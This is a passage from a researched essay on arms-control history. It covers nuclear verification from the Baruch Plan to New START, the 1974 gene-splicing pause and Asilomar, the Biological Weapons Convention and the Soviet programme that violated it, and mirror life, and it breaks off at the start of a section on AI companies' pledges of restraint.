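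International ownership of enrichment plants was meant to make cheating easier to spot. If countries could run their own plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for. Under the Baruch Plan, any enrichment plant outside the international authority's control would be a violation in itself.

Baruch still worried about how quickly a cheater could make a bomb. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years, but one that seized a plant from the authority might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted certain and immediate punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's committee had said nothing about punishment because it did not want to seem to mistrust the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

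The order of the steps was just as contentious. The authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under its control. The United States would release information and hand over its facilities in stages. It would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would also still have known how to make more. The Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet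 Union was building.

### Why Stalin refused

In August 1945, Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In private, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for inspection bodies, but within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes these exchanges, cautions that they do not show that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

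A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides more frankly that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up his.

The Americans did not bargain much either. They disagreed among themselves about the veto, but according to the Department of Energy they never considered changing the authority or the order of the steps. They were sending their troops home from Europe and saw the bomb as protection against the Soviet army. A concession on the veto therefore seems unlikely to have saved the plan. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). But the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan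 from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In 1947 the Soviet Union made a more modest proposal. A French scientific adviser at the talks wrote in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1986 that the proposal closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.

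### A test ban that needed no inspectors

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers expected. Fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Talks on banning nuclear tests began the next year and lasted eight years, mainly because the two sides could not agree on verification, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*.

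Underground tests caused most of the difficulty in verifying a test ban. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 experts from both sides designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships, and accepted that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. New American data then showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

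The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year, and the United States eventually said it could accept seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The two sides also disagreed about the area inspectors could search, who the inspectors would be and which tremors would justify a visit.

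The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept an informal moratorium on testing from November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by the moratorium but would give notice before testing. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks.

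The Soviet Union must have prepared its tests while the moratorium was still in force, since it exploded dozens of devices that autumn, including the most powerful bomb in history. This preparation did not violate the moratorium, which restricted only explosions, so a country could comply and still get a head start.

In 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and prohibited tests in the air, in space and under water, where both sides trusted their own ability to detect them. They finished the treaty in ten days. It also forbade any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting the test.

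The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

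### Counting missiles from space

By the early 1970s both superpowers had satellites that could photograph each other's missile bases. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements that relied on these satellites.

The first, a five-year Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including some under construction. At sea, the United States could increase its launchers from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, according to the official text and summary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The United States accepted lower totals partly because it had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and better technology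 for putting several warheads on one missile.

Satellites were well suited to checking this kind of limit because silos are large, stay in one place and take many months to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contrasts missiles with AI, which is much harder to count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them, and a joint commission discussed suspected violations. One early dispute concerned new Soviet silos, which the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists among the alleged breaches. The Soviet Union said they were control centres for launching other missiles, and later American intelligence supported this.

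The agreement's wording caused more trouble than concealment did. It barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets then replaced many of their light missiles with the much larger SS-19 without violating the agreement's text.

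The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country's missile defences to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty's preamble called such limits a "substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. If one country needs 1,000 warheads to reach their targets and its rival builds a defence that can stop 300, the first country can compensate by adding 300 warheads. That gives the rival a reason to enlarge its defence. With only 100 interceptors allowed, neither side had much reason to start this cycle.

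### More warheads on each missile

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries could therefore fit their missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States had begun doing so in 1970. The race moved from launchers to warheads much as the naval race had moved from battleships to cruisers.

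By about 1978 the American missile force looked like this:

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Minuteman II and Titan II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (submarines) | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| **All** | **1,710** | | **about 7,270** |

Polaris missiles carried three warheads each, but these could not be aimed at separate targets, so they count as one here. The number of launchers was the same as in 1972. With one warhead per missile, the total would have been 1,710, so MIRVs more than quadrupled it without breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union adopted MIRVs later but had larger missiles. Its 308 SS-18s could carry up to ten warheads each, or about 3,080 in all.

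MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 50 of the other side's missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80.

American and Soviet negotiators had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The United States wanted to ban tests, which would have preserved its lead because the Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs. It also wanted on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but not tests, so that it could catch up. Satellites could not have verified a ban on deployment, because they could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American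 policy in the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, partly solved the problem of counting warheads by treating every missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests, which the other side could observe with radar and other sensors. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

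### Inspectors arrive

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced the intrusive inspections that Soviet leaders had resisted for forty years. The Soviet Union had aimed mobile SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and the United States had responded by deploying its own missiles there from 1983. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

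A total ban was easier to verify than a quota. Under a quota, inspectors who find a missile have to establish whether it puts the country over its limit, but after the INF Treaty's deadline any missile of a banned type was illegal. Each side inspected the other's bases at short notice and watched the other destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union still made a permitted long-range missile with a first stage similar to the SS-20's, so American inspectors lived outside the factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

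The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

### How New START counted warheads

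The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, required deep cuts in long-range weapons and used on-site inspection. In 2010 the United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged figures for their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or retired a missile. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and put covers over the warheads. The inspectors could count the objects under the covers without learning how the warheads worked. If a base declared three warheads on a missile and the inspectors counted four, they had found a violation. The countries carried out more than 300 inspections in all.

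The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. It did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Detection from outside | Underground tests |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | Offensive missiles |
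| SALT Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads per missile; bombers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | On-site inspection | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads and their carriers | On-site inspection and data exchange | Stored and short-range weapons |

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty because of American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would stay within the limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

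### After the treaty

Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits after it expired, to give Russia and the United States time to negotiate. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the talks should have started "yesterday", because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

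On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits or steps towards them (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). China has traditionally said it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen, but Trump told Fox News that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up. Trump said this would be hard for him, though he also thought a country needed only about ten weapons. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, called the summit a missed opportunity and noted that the three countries had been holding a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

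Verification with China would have to start almost from nothing. The United States and China last held formal nuclear talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

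The old argument about underground tests has also resumed. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify what he meant. The energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

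The United States alleges that China has secretly resumed nuclear testing. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). In such a test, a country explodes a bomb inside a large underground space, which muffles the shock.

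A return to full nuclear testing would probably help the United States less than its rivals, because it already has data from more than 1,000 tests, while China has conducted about 45. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) cites experts who said other countries would test too and use the chance to catch up.

### Did the treaties restrain the race?

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count, puts Russia's total at 5,420, America's at 5,042 and China's at 620. Kristensen and colleagues object to officials who credit recent treaties for the fall, because most of it happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.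 The number that armed forces could use has been rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

Sceptics can make a good case that the treaties mostly recorded what each side already wanted. The 1963 test ban left both sides free to test underground. SALT froze the number of launchers when both countries were ready to add warheads instead, and the world's stockpile grew from a little over 40,000 warheads in 1972 to its peak in 1986. The ABM Treaty limited defences that nobody knew how to make effective. *Future Forces and Future Policies*, an assessment of the SALT agreements, praised the treaty for recognising that neither country could protect its population from missiles. In 1976 the United States closed the one missile-defence site that the treaty allowed it to keep, according to the Federation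 of American Scientists.

Some of the largest cuts also needed no treaty. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises within days. They did not agree to any inspections. Russia has since kept many more short-range weapons than the United States, but it has not greatly increased their number, even without a treaty limiting them. The Pentagon predicted a significant increase five years ago, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) finds that it has not happened so far.

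But the sceptics' argument works less well for the INF Treaty, under which both countries destroyed modern missiles they had recently deployed at great expense. Each had wanted its missiles as long as the other had some. Gorbachev's wish to end the confrontation made the treaty possible, but without inspections the United States probably would not have accepted his word. The ABM Treaty also came to restrain the United States, because by 2001 President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence, which the treaty forbade. He therefore withdrew from it and built one. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around defences. Russia might have developed them anyway, but the treaty's preamble had warned of this reaction.

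The end of New START should provide another test of whether treaty limits restrain deployment. Russia's declaration of 1,549 warheads could mean that the limit was holding it back or only that it had built up to the number allowed. Russia and the United States can now increase their deployed forces quickly by putting stored warheads on existing missiles (The Washington Times, 2026), and the United States has about 1,930 in reserve. New missiles would take much longer. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and the American Sentinel is at least four years late. If either side adds warheads, outsiders may be slow to find out, because the official figures and inspections ended along with the limits.

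## The pause on gene splicing and the ban on biological weapons

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, and nobody has since found a breach of that pause. Unlike the later nuclear treaties, the pause had no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had none either, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it from the start.

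### The experiment Berg dropped

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell typically uses as instructions for making a protein. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California at San Francisco (UCSF) and their colleagues showed how to copy genes in bacteria. They used an enzyme to cut DNA at particular points, leaving ends that stick to other DNA cut the same way. They joined a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One altered bacterium could multiply overnight into billions, each carrying the gene. Biologists call DNA joined this way recombinant.

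Worry about such experiments began slightly earlier. In 1970 Paul Berg of Stanford proposed joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to a virus that infects bacteria, and putting the result into bacteria. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory heard of the plan the next year and telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment.

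After Cohen and Boyer's work, many more laboratories could splice genes. Berg chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that explained the danger in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If altered bacteria escaped, their new genes might spread among people, animals and plants. The committee admitted it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any data existed.

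The committee asked scientists not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked them not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments with animal DNA, it only urged them to think carefully first. The pause would last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the DNA from spreading.

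### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cook-Deegan knows of no breach either. Someone might have cheated without being caught, but biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, which would have revealed the breach. Boyer and Cohen, two of the people best placed to race ahead, had publicly promised not to by signing the letter. The experimenters also had a selfish reason for caution, since they would probably have been the first people infected.

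Time's *Doomsday* compared the biologists' appeal to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. The physicists were asking colleagues to give up credit for work they had already done, whereas the biologists asked everyone to wait before starting.

The biologists also had other work to do during the pause. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes rapid progress in reading DNA and building it from chemicals before gene splicing fully resumed in 1976. Building genes from chemicals soon became a way around the rules.

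### What Asilomar decided

The committee had asked for an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 150 people gathered at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

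| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the room; weakened bacteria |
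| High | Making a virulent human microbe resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers and treated exhaust air; thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The most important new idea was to use weakened bacteria, bred to barely survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The later federal rules required that, for one class of these strains, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. At that limit, about ten of the roughly one billion bacteria in a millilitre of dense culture might do so, and about 100,000 might in ten litres. This helps explain why the participants postponed experiments with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They also postponed copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and DNA containing toxin genes.

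Berg and colleagues conceded that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", and expected to revise them as evidence came in. A scientist who thought a precaution excessive could therefore try to prove it unnecessary rather than break it.

### Rules attached to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules at once and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976 for all the recombinant DNA research it paid for. It could enforce them without a new law by withholding money. Charles Thomas's grants for this research at Harvard stopped for five months when investigators looked into his laboratory's missing paperwork, although they concluded that he had followed the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two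 patients abroad without permission. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, but Cook-Deegan finds that privately funded researchers mostly followed them. Like the Japanese car makers who capped horsepower, they had reason to avoid provoking legislation. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research within a few years, and a scandal might have helped one to pass.

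Local rules added to the unevenness. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, banned the research until a citizens' committee had reviewed it, and lifted the ban only in early 1977.

### The race for insulin

People with diabetes took insulin from pigs and cattle. In the mid-1970s the prospect of a shortage made wary officials more willing to turn to genetic engineers, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. Three groups set out to make bacteria produce insulin. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. The third was Genentech, a company Boyer founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson. Genentech paid for research at Boyer's UCSF laboratory and at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles.

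The university teams started with messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, and turned it back into DNA. This taught them more about how genes work. Genentech's partners at City of Hope, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, built the gene chemically. Itakura had cut the time this took from years to weeks. They had asked the NIH to fund a trial with a simpler hormone, somatostatin, but the agency turned them down, so Genentech paid for it. In August 1977 they had bacteria making somatostatin.

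### An uncertified plasmid at San Francisco

UCSF had won the first round of the race a few months earlier by copying the rat insulin gene, but it had broken the rules. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory, but scientists could not use it until the agency's director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval secondhand, by telephone. He apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and started work.

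The team learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept examining the bacteria until at least early March, when Ullrich confirmed that he had the gene. By then Goodman was talking to Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved." Four days later, after Rutter had spoken informally to an NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the team sent *Science* a paper describing the gene, which it said it had copied with pMB9.

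*Science* exposed the breach in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning how the California team had worked so much faster than Harvard's. The official investigations ended without punishment.

Much more came out in the 1990s, when the university and Lilly fought over the patent. A federal judge found that the team had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiments and had published results from it as if they came from pMB9. Gilbert, the team's old rival, testified that most of the published fragments were unlikely to have turned up again in a fresh experiment. The judge refused to enforce the patent, saying that nobody could know whether the university would have applied first if it had obeyed the same rules as its competitors. In 1997 an appeals court reversed that part of the ruling, reasoning that breaking a safety rule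 did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent, but it held the main claims invalid on other grounds.

The breach endangered nobody, because pBR322 proved safer than the plasmid the team was supposed to use. But it gave the team a head start of about three months.

### Human insulin and the way round the rules

The NIH guidelines made natural human DNA much harder to work with than rat DNA, because they required containment that few places outside military germ-warfare laboratories could offer. Gilbert's team got bacteria to make rat insulin in 1978, then spent a month working with its human material at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip. The team discovered only after a good deal of work that its material was contaminated. Ullrich went to a Lilly laboratory in France, where the rules were slightly looser,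 and contamination spoiled his experiments too.

Genentech did not have to travel because the guidelines, Stern reports, did not cover copying synthetic DNA. Its scientists therefore needed only minimal precautions and could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. On 24 August 1978, working at City of Hope, they got bacteria to make the two chains of human insulin and joined the chains. In November, Gilbert said that Goodman's group still could not get *E. coli* to read the insulin gene, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978).

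Stern thinks the rules mattered less to the outcome than Genentech's concentration on a single product, since the universities also had students to train and scientific questions to answer. He thinks Ullrich would have finished behind Genentech even if the French experiments had worked. Gilbert might have finished at about the same time as Genentech if the month at Porton Down had gone well, but his method was further from a product that could be sold.

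The NIH rules bound only scientists who took its money and used natural genes in the United States, so the race moved towards private money, synthetic genes and foreign laboratories. The exemption for synthetic genes made sense because it rewarded a safer method. Biologists worried that random pieces of human DNA might include hidden viruses, whereas a synthetic gene contained only the sequence its makers had chosen. The exemption for privately funded companies had no such justification, because the source of funding does not affect how dangerous the bacteria are.

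The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979 as evidence accumulated that the early fears were exaggerated. Cook-Deegan writes that scientists were willing to hold back for a short time, but doubts that they would have tolerated strict limits for much longer, because the rewards for copying valuable genes were large.

### A ban on purposes

Asilomar's organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, came into force a month after the meeting. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not make weapons or equipment to deliver such germs or toxins. A 1925 treaty had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

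Whether work is legal under the convention therefore depends on its purpose. A state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Counting stockpiles would not solve the problem, because germs multiply. With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half hour has about a trillion descendants after 20 hours. A state could destroy its stock in front of inspectors and regrow it from one frozen vial.

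The convention does not provide for routine inspections, mainly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them and the United States did not insist. President Richard Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Since the United States was giving up its own weapons anyway, an unverified promise from others looked better than none. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

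### The programme behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded its leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and in the mid-1970s they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs as a cover. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

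In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a weapons plant but had no right to inspect it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, Matthew Meselson, led a team that visited the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

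The programme became known mainly through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits ended within a few years, before foreigners had seen Russia's main military laboratories.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, honest members could neither catch the Soviet Union nor convincingly show that they had stopped their own weapons work. An army also loses little by keeping a weapon secret, whereas a biologist who hid a gene-splicing experiment lost the credit for it.

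### The failure of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a state determined to cheat, but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of research on defences against biological weapons.

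This argument was strong for a small secret laboratory, because inspectors who find a fermentation tank cannot tell what it held last month, and a violator could clean up before they came. It was weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one. Biopreparat would have had to declare dozens of sites, give each a believable civilian purpose and keep thousands of employees to the same story under questioning. An inspection regime that made cheating on that scale difficult would have been useful even if it missed some small laboratories.

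In December 2001 the United States also tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up. Members created a new working group in 2022 to consider verification and other ways of strengthening the convention. The convention seems to have discouraged most states from building such weapons, and no state now openly defends having them.

### Mirror organisms

In the 2020s biologists again asked one another to hold back, this time before anyone could make the organisms in question, called mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things consistently use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned that such organisms could endanger living things, as CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts.

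Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria all work by fitting molecules of the usual handedness. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) explains that they might therefore fail against a mirror bacterium, which could spread through people, crops and wildlife. But the bacterium might struggle to find food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that an engineer could design a mirror bacterium to use others.

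Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her project, much as Berg had given up his. Governments in Europe, the United States and China funded work on mirror life as recently as 2019, but Ireland knows of no group now trying to build a mirror organism.

Holding back from mirror life is weak evidence of restraint, because nobody could create a mirror cell soon. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it could become possible in ten to 30 years. Researchers also give up little by holding back today. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

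Deciding which earlier steps to give up is harder. Scientists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but they have not made a complete mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. A mirror ribosome would be useful for manufacturing drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could lower the cost of making such a bacterium and increase the number of people able to try.

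Some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror life, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). No treaty deals with mirror life directly. The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs of any origin, so it already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not out of curiosity. A RAND summary from August, quoted in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), found no concerted effort to govern the research, although people now recognise the need for one.

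Funders could refuse to pay for such work, as the NIH did with forbidden experiments in 1976, but this would again not restrain privately funded researchers. A ban on mirror bacteria might also have to last indefinitely, whereas the scientists who paused their work in 1974 expected to resume once they had learned to contain the bacteria. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. Detection could help expose a violation, but if the warnings are right, it might come too late if a mirror bacterium had already escaped.

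## Attempts to slow the race in frontier AI

The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 named the experiments they wanted everyone to postpone, and everyone seems to have complied. AI companies have talked about restraint since 2018, but by early December 2026 they had not agreed on any common limit to how fast they develop more capable models. Several have promised tests, audits or access for outside inspectors. Two, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each delayed work on one of their own models.

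### Promises from 2018 to early 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, though the terms might vary. OpenAI aimed to build AGI itself, but worried that the last stage would become a race without time for safety.

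This limited only OpenAI, and only near the end of the race. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival qualified, and Felstead points out that the charter sets no criteria for that decision.

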